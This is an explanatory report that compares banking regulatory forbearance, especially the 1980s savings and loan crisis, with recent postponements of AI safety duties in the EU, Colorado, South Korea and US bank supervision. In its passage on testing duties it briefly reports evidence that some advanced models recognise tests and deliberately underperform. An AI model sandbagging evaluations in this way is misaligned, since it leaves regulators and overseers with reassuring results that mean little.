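# Postponing AI safety obligations: when delay builds capacity and when it compounds risk

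## What regulatory forbearance is and how far banks resemble AI developers

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply or enforce a requirement, usually for a stated period. The term comes mainly from banking, where supervisors have often let weak banks stay open with less capital to absorb losses than the rules require. Governments have begun to do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI) by postponing, softening or suspending safety duties they had placed on companies that build or use AI systems. Economists have measured the effects of forbearance on banks for decades. Their findings can help in judging a delay to AI duties, but only to the extent that AI developers resemble banks in the ways that produced those effects.

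Regulatory forbearance is a concession to a lender. Lenders also use "forbearance" for concessions to a struggling borrower, as the Open Risk Manual's *Forbearance* entry explains.

### How an insolvent bank can cost more by staying open

A bank takes deposits, which it owes to its customers, and lends out most of the money. Its capital is the value of its assets, including those loans, minus what it owes. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, and it absorbs losses first. When loans lose value, capital shrinks by the same amount, and depositors are safe until it runs out. A bank that owes more than its assets are worth is insolvent, even if its published accounts suggest otherwise.

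A bank's accounts can show it as solvent for years after its assets have become worth less than its debts. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, gives the example of a $100,000 loan paying 8 percent interest. If market rates rise, a buyer might pay only $80,000 for that loan, but the bank still owes the full $100,000 deposit that funded it. The bank may keep listing the loan at its original value as long as the borrower keeps paying. It can also stay open, because depositors rarely all ask for their money at once.

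Deposit insurance guarantees that customers will get their deposits back, up to a set limit, if their bank fails. It calms panics, but it also removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does with their money. This creates moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. Supervision is meant to limit that risk-taking. Examiners inspect a bank's loans and records, and supervisors act on the findings. They can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, remove its managers, demand more capital or, as a last resort, have it closed.

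An invented bank shows why the timing of closure matters. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Healthy | After loan losses | Left open, bet succeeds | Left open, bet fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 102 | 78 |
| Deposits owed | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Capital | 6 | −4 | 8 | −16 |
| Insurer's cost on closure | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

If the supervisor closes the bank straight after the loan losses, the insurer pays $4 million and the owners get nothing. Suppose the supervisor instead leaves the bank open, and the owners put money into a property scheme with an even chance of gaining or losing $12 million. The scheme makes nothing on average, but it is still attractive to the owners, who end up with $8 million half the time and are no worse off the other half, an average gain of $4 million. The insurer's expected cost doubles to $8 million. If the scheme had only one chance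 in four of success, it would lose $6 million on average. The owners would still gain an average of $2 million, and the insurer's expected cost would rise to $12 million.

The FDIC history calls this behaviour a gamble for resurrection. Deposit insurance makes it worse because an insolvent bank can attract new deposits by offering high interest, then use them to place larger bets. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) reports that many US thrifts, savings institutions that lend mainly for housing, did this during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

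Leaving a weak bank open is sometimes reasonable. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017) sets out the case for doing so, which is that open banks keep lending and some losses turn out to be temporary. In the invented example, if the $10 million loss came from a brief rise in interest rates and the supervisor forbade new risks, waiting might have cost the insurer nothing. Forbearance causes trouble when owners with nothing left to lose can gamble with money that someone else has guaranteed.

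### Ignoring an old rule and postponing a new one

*Thrift Industry* (1987), a report for the US Senate by the congressional auditor GAO, describes forbearance as giving a troubled thrift more time to work out its problems instead of closing or merging it. The regulator could inflate the thrift's reported capital by counting items that ordinary accounting would exclude, so that the thrift appeared to meet the minimum. It could also keep the official minimum but say that it was unlikely to enforce it. According to GAO, the regulator granted forbearance either because it believed that the thrift could recover or because it wanted to put off spending the insurance fund's reserves.

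Both methods relax a rule that already applies, whereas most AI delays postpone the start of a new duty. Bank regulators have done both. During the coronavirus pandemic, an article in American Banker contrasted two measures by US regulators. One relaxed the existing treatment of restructured loans, and regulators kept each bank's use of it confidential. The other postponed the effect of a new accounting standard for expected loan losses on banks' capital, and any analyst could work out how the postponement changed a listed bank's reported capital.

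Most of the evidence on banks concerns rules already in force, which affects how far it applies to AI duties that have not yet taken effect. A supervisor who declines to enforce a capital minimum usually helps particular banks that have fallen below it, and has at least some figures showing by how much. A government that postpones a new AI duty helps every firm the duty would have covered, including those that were ready. It may not know how far short the others are, because no firm has yet had to demonstrate compliance.

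Firms' expectations matter for both banks and AI developers. In *Bank Capital Forbearance*, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2019) modelled how banks short of capital interact with a supervisor who can force them to rebuild it. Forbearance arises in their model because the supervisor cannot commit in advance to being strict, and the public cost of intervening and limited supervisory capacity worsen the problem. Banks have less incentive to comply when they doubt the supervisor's resolve. It is reasonable to expect the same of an AI developer that has seen one deadline postponed and suspects the next will be too. The model does not estimate how strong this effect would be outside banking.

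### Matching the parts

For an AI developer, the counterpart of a bank's capital shortfall is a safety shortfall, the gap between the precautions the developer has taken and those that a duty would require. It might consist of missing tests, weak monitoring or poor control over who can use a system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to make the idea measurable by adapting six mechanisms from bank regulation, most of them from Basel III, the international bank standards drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal covers systems that AI companies use internally. Riskier systems would need larger "safety buffers", meaning more testing, more independent audits and tighter controls.

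One of Mehta's measures is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used to train a model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and among users, with A and R each scored from 0 to 1 against the most advanced or widespread systems in the industry. Another measure adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the testers' independence and access. A thousand hours from a fully independent tester would count as 1,000 if the tester could inspect the model's internals, but as 200 if the tester could only query it. Mehta calls the access weights illustrative placeholders. AI regulators do not yet have an equivalent of the reported capital ratio, which bank supervisors can compare with a legal minimum.

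The public is in the deposit insurer's position, although it never agreed to the role and collects no premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes two ways a company can escape part of the cost of the harm it causes. It may have too few assets to pay, or it may expect the government to step in. Either one limits the company's potential losses and so weakens its reason to take care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster, so it is exposed to the losses whether or not it has set up an insurance scheme.

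Repaying depositors makes them whole, but no payment restores a life, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that governments could not pay for harm on an existential scale either. The incentives also differ. The owners of an insolvent bank gamble because they have already lost their stake, a motive that is weaker for a successful AI developer, which has a great deal to lose from a disaster. Trout points out that frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, are also racing for market share, which distorts how they divide research spending. Delaying AI safety obligations can therefore add to risk even when no developer is close to failure, but the bank evidence does not show how much risk this competition adds.

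Finally, the AI regulator corresponds to the bank supervisor. They are most alike in that both depend heavily on information that the regulated firms hold. This dependence is central to the most complete recent argument for comparing the two fields.

### Paech's case that AI regulation is repeating finance

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026), the financial-law scholar Philipp Paech argues that governments regulating AI and digital platforms face the difficulties that financial regulators faced, and often failed to overcome, before 2008. Firms operate across borders that national supervisors cannot cross. Products change faster than legislation, risk spreads through largely hidden networks, and companies know far more than their regulators. By Paech's account, some $60 trillion of bank-like activity took place almost entirely out of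 regulators' sight before the crisis. Today's equivalent is an algorithmic system whose developer discloses how it works late, only in part, or not at all.

Paech concludes that "delay is never neutral". Each year without a rule lets business practices settle, which makes them harder to undo later, both technically and politically. For example, Paech notes that when the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, it exempted systems already in use before the new deadlines, so a longer delay means more exempt systems.

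The argument rests on *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper by Paech and Cohen for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They used case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance to identify six shared challenges, including gaps in information and the way early choices about when to intervene constrain later ones. They also found features that make the digital case harder, including the speed of technical change and the opacity of algorithms. Paech names a political difficulty as well. After 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability, while governments disagree about how to balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation.

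Case studies of this sort can show how a practice becomes entrenched, but not how much damage one more year of waiting does or whether a particular duty would have prevented the harm. The argument does not always favour speed, since Paech also blames the pre-crisis failures on fixed rulebooks that aged badly and wants regulators to be able to revise rules as they learn. A government could cite that point to support a short delay to repair a defective rule, but less easily to support a delay in which nobody works on the rule.

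### Where the comparison weakens

Bank losses can eventually be measured in money, though forbearance can hide them for a while. The Government of India (2021) warned in its annual Economic Survey that prolonged forbearance overstates banks' capital and creates a false sense of security. But when a bank closes, somebody has to value its assets and pay its depositors, so the size of its losses becomes known. Many AI harms are never recorded as losses. A person wrongly refused a job by an automated system may not know that it happened. Mehta points out that AI has no accounting identity for an auditor to check, and no market in which a developer's trading partners continually reprice its risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even insurers have not priced most of their exposure to AI agents, systems that act with little or no human oversight,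 because it falls under policies written for other purposes. A period without reported harm after an AI obligation is postponed is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar period in banking, where such evidence is already weak.

Banks can also recover with time. Profits add to capital, and if interest rates fall, the value of the loan in the FDIC's example rises from $80,000 back towards $100,000. An AI developer's profits do not make its systems safer unless the company spends them on safety, and the hazard may grow in the meantime. Trout and colleagues find that the capabilities of AI agents are improving faster than their reliability. They think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death suits in 2025. A few cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites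 AI risk. They also report steady gains in the accuracy and alignment of successive models. Their report does establish that a developer's position can worsen during a delay even as its products improve.

AI also changes faster than banking. Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters and credit cycles at several years. A two-year postponement would cover part of one credit cycle but could span several generations of AI models.

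Closing a failed bank stops its owners from adding to the loss. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to withdraw it from service, which a developer can do while the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run it. No regulator can retrieve every copy afterwards. If postponing a safety duty allows a release that the duty would have prevented, ending the delay does not undo the release.

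One difference between banks and AI developers is a reason for more patience with AI. When bank supervisors chose to overlook capital requirements, banks already knew how to calculate the ratio, supervisors knew how to check it, and a bank that fell short knew it could raise money, sell assets or shrink. Many AI duties lack such established methods. Mehta notes evidence that some advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it, so a regulator that enforced a testing duty today might collect reassuring results that meant little. Delaying such a duty gives up less protection than ignoring a capital minimum did, provided that somebody uses the time to develop a better test. A duty to report serious incidents is closer to a capital rule because companies can comply without waiting for new science, so the bank evidence applies much more directly to postponing it.

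## Establishing what has been postponed, and why

Officials who delay AI rules often postpone only one part of a law, or keep every duty in place and stop issuing fines, but announcements tend to describe the whole law as paused. These details affect how far the banking evidence applies, so anyone judging a delay needs to establish which duty officials have postponed, what form the delay takes and what reason they gave.

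### Four forms of delay

| Form | Case | What companies must do meanwhile | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start date | European Union duties for high-risk AI systems | Nothing under the postponed duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Duty in force, fines deferred | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Comply, with little risk of a fine | 22 January 2027 at the earliest |
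| Carve-out from guidance | US guidance on banks' models, April 2026 | Meet their existing legal obligations, without specific guidance | No date set |
| Delay followed by repeal | Colorado's 2024 AI act | Nothing under the act | Never; the state replaced the act before it applied |

Ignoring a postponed duty is legal for companies in Europe and Colorado but illegal for those in South Korea, although they will probably not be penalized. The US banking agencies had no start date to postpone, because they left the newest kinds of AI out of a non-binding document.

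### The European Union's later start dates

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations start at different times over the following three years. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety components of certain regulated products. These areas include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

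The European Commission proposed changing the timetable on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers adopted the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

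| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
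| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement is therefore 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for products. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause, and the table supports that warning.

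Lawmakers gave their reasons for the postponement in the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the binding articles. In Recital 2, they wrote that late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to govern the rules and assess products had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In Recital 40, they added that guidance was also late and that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs, which neither recital estimates. They placed most of the fault with public authorities and standards bodies, and did not accuse companies of deliberately moving slowly.

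The same regulation also makes permanent changes that are easy to miss in a debate about dates. Since February 2025, the act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery from the act's main regime to the machinery law, which the Commission must amend so that matching requirements apply by August 2028. But they strengthened enforcement by giving the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose daily penalties. Judging whether the EU softened its rules requires considering these changes separately from the postponement.

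The EU took another way of phasing in duties for developers of general-purpose models, the broadly capable systems behind products such as chatbots. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. Lawmakers wrote that gap into the original act, so developers knew from the start how long it would last. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*, by 이 and 남 (2026) for ZDNet Korea, reported that the power to penalise them began on schedule in August 2026.

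### How Europe received the delay

European industry had asked for more than it got. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called in an open letter for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back, and that the EU should use the pause to simplify the rules.

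Their argument is most persuasive where a duty depends on a harmonised standard. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the act. Without one, the company has to decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight, and it may have to redo the work when the standard appears. A large company can hire lawyers and engineers to do this twice, but a small one may give up on the product. The argument is weaker for duties that a company could carry out from the text of the law alone.

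Civil society groups objected to the whole package of digital reforms that included the AI changes. In November 2025 a coalition of 127 organisations, including trade unions, described it as the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but worried about how postponement would affect fundamental rights. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. The legal scholar Philipp Paech objected to the exemption for systems already in use.

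Recital 2 states that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the act seeks to achieve. That may be accurate for the rules that will eventually apply, since the central high-risk requirements survive, but it is hard to accept for the period before those rules apply. A job applicant rejected by an automated system in early 2027 can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the system's supplier will have had no duty under the AI Act to test it for bias.

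### How Colorado's delay ended in repeal

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required developers and business users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Business users also had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with open reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026.

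They tried to do so at a special session in August 2025. Legislators, technology companies and consumer groups could not agree on who should bear responsibility when a system discriminated, so the legislature changed only the act's effective date, to 30 June 2026. The extra five months were for further negotiation. Nobody was waiting for a technical standard or a new regulator, since the state's attorney general was to enforce the act.

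Meanwhile, pressure from outside the state grew. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, on the ground that it might make AI models give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it violated the right to free speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May Colorado repealed and replaced the act.

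The replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The 2024 act aimed to make companies look for discrimination before it occurred, whereas the new law mostly helps individuals respond afterwards. From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people when they use automated technology to help make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a way to correct wrong data and request human review.

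Polis had wanted changes to the act since the day he signed it, and xAI could have sued whatever the start date, so the postponement does not fully explain why the act was replaced. But it kept the act from applying while opponents organised, so legislators who debated the replacement had no record of what the original duties cost or prevented. This is a warning about delaying a rule because people disagree with it. Extra time does not favour either side of such a dispute, and few people will defend a rule that has never applied because few have benefited from it.

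### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated material and to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, a category close to Europe's high-risk systems. Beforehand, businesses asked the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend the duties. The ministry refused and offered to suspend fines instead (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

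*South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the ministry promised a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines, and set up a support desk to help companies comply. The US government's International Trade Administration adds that the ministry can make exceptions in unusual circumstances. Suspending investigations gives up more than suspending fines, because without investigations a regulator depends on what companies choose to reveal to learn who is falling short.

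*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, argues that South Korea's government set out to neutralise its own AI law. It quotes ministry documents that seek an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". By contrast, 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reported that the country's choice of guidance over punishment in the first year was attracting interest as a model for other governments. The headline attributes that view to Amazon's cloud-computing business, which stands to benefit from light enforcement.

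The support desk's records are some evidence of what companies lack. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Eight months after the law took effect, and with detailed guidelines already published, companies were still unsure how to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact. Companies that contact a help desk are probably among the more conscientious, so the figures are little guide to those that have ignored the law.

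In December 2026 the grace period was still running. The promise was for "at least" one year, with no maximum, so fines could begin in late January 2027 or much later. The ministry is also rewriting its criteria for high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, with a final deadline in the first half of that year, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If that work slips past January, the ministry will have to either enforce criteria it is about to replace or extend the grace period.

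Officials presented the grace period as time for companies to adjust, but it has also become time to renegotiate the rules, and the law itself may change too. 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the ministry set up a group of about 50 people from academia, industry and civil society in March 2026 to propose improvements, and that a smaller team began drafting amendments in September. Where members disagree sharply, the drafters may offer alternative versions of a clause. In October a national business federation asked for 19 changes, according to 박 (2026) in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. It complained, among other things, that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers.

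### The gap in US bank guidance

Banks use statistical models to make decisions such as who gets a loan. In 2011, US supervisors adopted common guidance on managing the risk that such a model is wrong or that staff misuse it, and they replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also announces a future public request for information about banks' use of AI, but gives no date for guidance on the excluded systems.

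This is the mildest of the four forms because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors have committed not to criticise a bank for departing from it. But banks still lost a shared reference point. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to manage the technology they understand least. AI will probably keep changing quickly, so the supervisors' reason for leaving it out, its novelty, could justify leaving it out every year.

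Supervisors have since filled part of the gap. In September a body representing state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk categories for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework focuses more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can move money may deserve closer scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

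The framework, however, creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). So in December 2026, an examiner had a list of questions to ask about a bank's AI agents, but the bank had no agreed standard for a good answer. Examiners may ask these questions more often. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who described growing efforts by bank regulators to contain AI risks.

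### Federal attempts to suspend state laws

In every case so far, the government that created a duty or issued guidance also decided to relax it. But in the United States, federal politicians have tried to suspend duties that states imposed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

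An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by December 2026 these federal efforts had not suspended the main state laws on advanced AI. California's had applied since the start of the year. Colorado's experience shows that federal pressure can still make a law harder to keep, both legally and politically.

Supporters of a federal suspension argue mainly that companies should not face 50 different sets of rules. That dispute is about who should regulate AI, so giving every state expert staff and finished standards would not help resolve it. The House bill also contained no federal safety duties to replace those it would have suspended. A ten-year suspension on those terms would be a repeal for most practical purposes, because many generations of AI models would come and go before it ended.

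### Start dates set in advance

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law itself set that starting date, so the year or so in between is time for developers to prepare rather than a postponement.

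A year of lead time can do as much harm as a year's delay, because the public goes without the protection for a similar time. But moving a date shortly before it arrives also rewards companies that did not prepare and gives companies a new reason to doubt the regulator's resolve. In the EU, the power to issue fines over general-purpose models took effect on time, which makes the wait for it ordinary lead time, while the duties for high-risk systems were delayed. A wait counts as a delay if officials changed a date, or an expectation of enforcement, that companies could already rely on.

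### Sorting the stated reasons

The reasons officials have given for these delays fall into four groups.

| Stated reason | What is said to be lacking | Where officials gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing standards | An agreed way to comply or to check compliance | EU high-risk duties; US bank guidance |
| Missing regulator | Authorities or assessors able to apply the rule | EU high-risk duties |
| Unready firms | Time for companies to change products and procedures | South Korea's grace period; EU marking of AI-generated content |
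| Disputed rule | Agreement on what the duty should be, or who should impose it | Colorado; federal attempts to suspend state laws |

The bank guidance fits its group loosely. Supervisors cited the technology's novelty and did not mention standards, but they lacked a settled view of how a bank should manage the technology.

A regulator can have motives for a delay other than the reason it states. The US thrift regulator wanted to put off spending the insurance fund's reserves, and an AI regulator might want to avoid a fight with a large employer or hide the fact that it has not hired any inspectors. One check is to compare the stated reason with what officials do with the extra time. South Korea's ministry opened a help desk and published guidelines, as one would expect if companies were unready. It also worked on amending the law, which suggests that the rule was in dispute as well.

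Another check is whether the reason covers everything that officials postponed. The EU's reason, that technical standards are missing, does not. It is a good reason to delay requirements on accuracy or robustness, which engineers need an agreed way to measure. But lawmakers also delayed simpler duties in the same chapter until the same dates. One requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and employers can do this without a European technical standard. Another requires organisations to keep the records that such a system generates automatically.

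## Testing whether time will cure the shortage

Officials who postpone an obligation because of a shortage are predicting that the shortage will ease while they wait. US bank supervisors made similar predictions in the 1980s about interest rates, farm incomes and foreign borrowers' ability to repay. Some of the banks they allowed to stay open recovered, and others became far more expensive to close. The results depended on what had caused the banks' trouble and what supervisors required in exchange for more time.

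### How savings and loans stayed insolvent after interest rates fell

In 1980 the United States had about 4,000 federally insured savings and loan associations (S&Ls). They had issued fixed-rate mortgages of up to 30 years, funded by deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. Thomson records that the interest rate on three-month US government debt then peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981. S&Ls had to pay depositors more interest to keep them, while their old mortgages earned the same as before. According to the FDIC history of the crisis, the industry went from a profit of $0.8 billion in 1980 to a loss of $4.6 billion in 1981.

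By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls were insolvent even by accounts that still listed mortgages at their original value. A national commission later estimated that closing them would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem, and many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell.

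The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated S&Ls, responded by making the shortage of capital harder to see. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. It let S&Ls spread losses from selling old loans over ten years. A healthy S&L that took over an insolvent one could list the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and, from July 1982, write it off over as long as 40 years. Within 18 months goodwill, which could not be used to repay depositors, had grown from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, two-thirds of the capital that S&Ls reported to the Bank Board.

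Congress tried to rescue savings and loans (S&Ls) by letting them earn more. The Garn–St Germain Act of October 1982 allowed them to make more commercial and consumer loans. It also removed the limit on how much of a property's value they could lend, so an S&L could finance the full appraised value of a building project. The act let regulators set minimum capital at whatever level they found satisfactory, instead of within a range fixed by law. A 1980 law had already raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and in April 1982 the Bank Board dropped a rule requiring federally chartered stock S&Ls to have at least 400 shareholders. A single investor with little money could now buy an S&L, attract insured deposits and lend them to property developers.

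S&L assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Construction loans were especially attractive because an S&L could report income on them before the developer had repaid anything. On a two-year loan of $1 million, it might charge $240,000 in interest and $40,000 in fees, lend the developer $1.28 million to cover everything, and pay itself the $280,000 out of that loan.

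Interest rates fell, as officials had hoped, and were back in single digits by August 1982. The industry as a whole made a profit the next year, but the number of insolvent S&Ls kept rising.

| Year | Industry profit or loss ($ billion) | Insolvent S&Ls at year-end | Assets of insolvent S&Ls ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.8 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1981 | −4.6 | 112 | 28.5 |
| 1982 | −4.1 | 415 | 220.0 |
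| 1983 | 1.9 | 515 | 284.6 |
| 1985 | 3.7 | 705 | 358.3 |
| 1987 | −7.8 | 672 | 353.8 |
| 1988 | −13.4 | 508 | 297.3 |

One reason is that lower rates helped S&Ls less than higher rates had hurt them. Thomson points out that when rates fall, borrowers can pay off an expensive mortgage with a cheaper one, so the lender loses the high interest it was counting on. More importantly, many S&Ls had replaced their interest-rate problem with bad assets, particularly property in the Southwest, and these accounted for almost all of the industry's remaining trouble by 1987. Officials had forecast interest rates correctly, but they had not asked what S&Ls would do while waiting for them to fall.

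The Bank Board began to restrict growth and tighten its accounting rules in 1984. But because it had earlier relaxed those rules, it could not act against an S&L until the S&L was insolvent under the looser standard. Industry lobbyists fought attempts to give FSLIC more money in 1986 and 1987, and the $10.8 billion that Congress approved in 1987 was too little. In 1989 Congress abolished both the Bank Board and FSLIC, and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with failed S&Ls. The clean-up cost about $160 billion, although waiting did not cause all of that.

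One way to judge the forecast is to follow every thrift that was in trouble at the start, including those that recovered. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, cite such a count by a researcher named Rudolph. Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting in 1982, 92 had merged or closed by 1987, 77 were still open and insolvent, and 68, or 29 percent, were solvent again. Some of those 68 had raised money from outside investors, which a strict regulator would have required, so fewer than 68 recovered through time and lower interest rates alone.

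Some economists dispute that forbearance failed. Kane and Yu also describe work by Benston and Carhill, who analysed thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989 and concluded that waiting had paid off for taxpayers. They argued that many troubled thrifts did not gamble. That is probably true, but a regulator also has to plan for the thrifts that do gamble, because a few fast-growing ones can outweigh the rest. Empire Savings in Texas grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

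### The same shock under tighter terms

Mutual savings banks were another kind of thrift, concentrated in the Northeast. They had no shareholders, and the FDIC insured them. They too had put depositors' money into long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and bonds. The FDIC's *The Mutual Savings Bank Crisis* reports that they lost nearly $3.3 billion from 1980 to 1982, more than 28 percent of their reserves at the end of 1980. Most of their borrowers were still paying, so if interest rates fell, the assets would regain much of their value.

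Between November 1981 and October 1982, the FDIC arranged mergers for 11 of these banks that were failing, rather than wait for them to recover. The mergers cost about $1.8 billion, or 12 percent of the 11 banks' assets. In most assisted mergers, the FDIC required the senior managers to leave. It announced a programme of forbearance only in December 1982, using a power in the Garn–St Germain Act to buy "net worth certificates" from weak banks.

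The certificates created capital on paper. The FDIC's *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a chapter of guidance on failing banks, gives the example of a bank with assets of 1,000 and debts of 1,050, and so capital of −50. The bank issues a certificate for 100 to the FDIC and receives an FDIC promissory note for 100 in exchange, with no cash changing hands. The note raises the bank's assets to 1,100 and the certificate counts as capital, so its reported capital rises to 50, or 4.55 percent of assets.

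This capital was no more real than the goodwill at S&Ls, but banks had to meet strict conditions to get it. To qualify, a bank had to have capital of no more than 3 percent of assets and recent losses not caused by mismanagement, and it had to submit a business plan with a two-year budget and ways to cut expenses. Once admitted, it could not merge, convert to shareholder ownership or change its business without the FDIC's permission. The FDIC watched it closely and did not let it try to grow out of its problems. When the bank became profitable again, it had to use a third of its net operating income to retire the certificates. After seven years, the FDIC could demand repayment of whatever remained.

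The programme admitted 29 savings banks with about $40 billion in assets. Of these, 22 needed no further help and eventually retired their certificates, though two of them failed more than four years later. The other seven needed more assistance, which cost below $420 million according to the FDIC's history of the crisis and about $480 million according to its guidance. Both figures are under 5 percent of the seven banks' assets.

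Falling interest rates explain much of the recovery, as the FDIC history acknowledges. By the time the programme began, lower rates had already brought most savings banks back to around break-even. Selection also raised the recovery rate, because the FDIC had merged 11 of the failing banks beforehand and then rejected applicants it thought were badly run. Since the 29 banks were carefully chosen and conditions were improving, the recovery of 22 of them is no guide to how many of the original group time alone would have saved.

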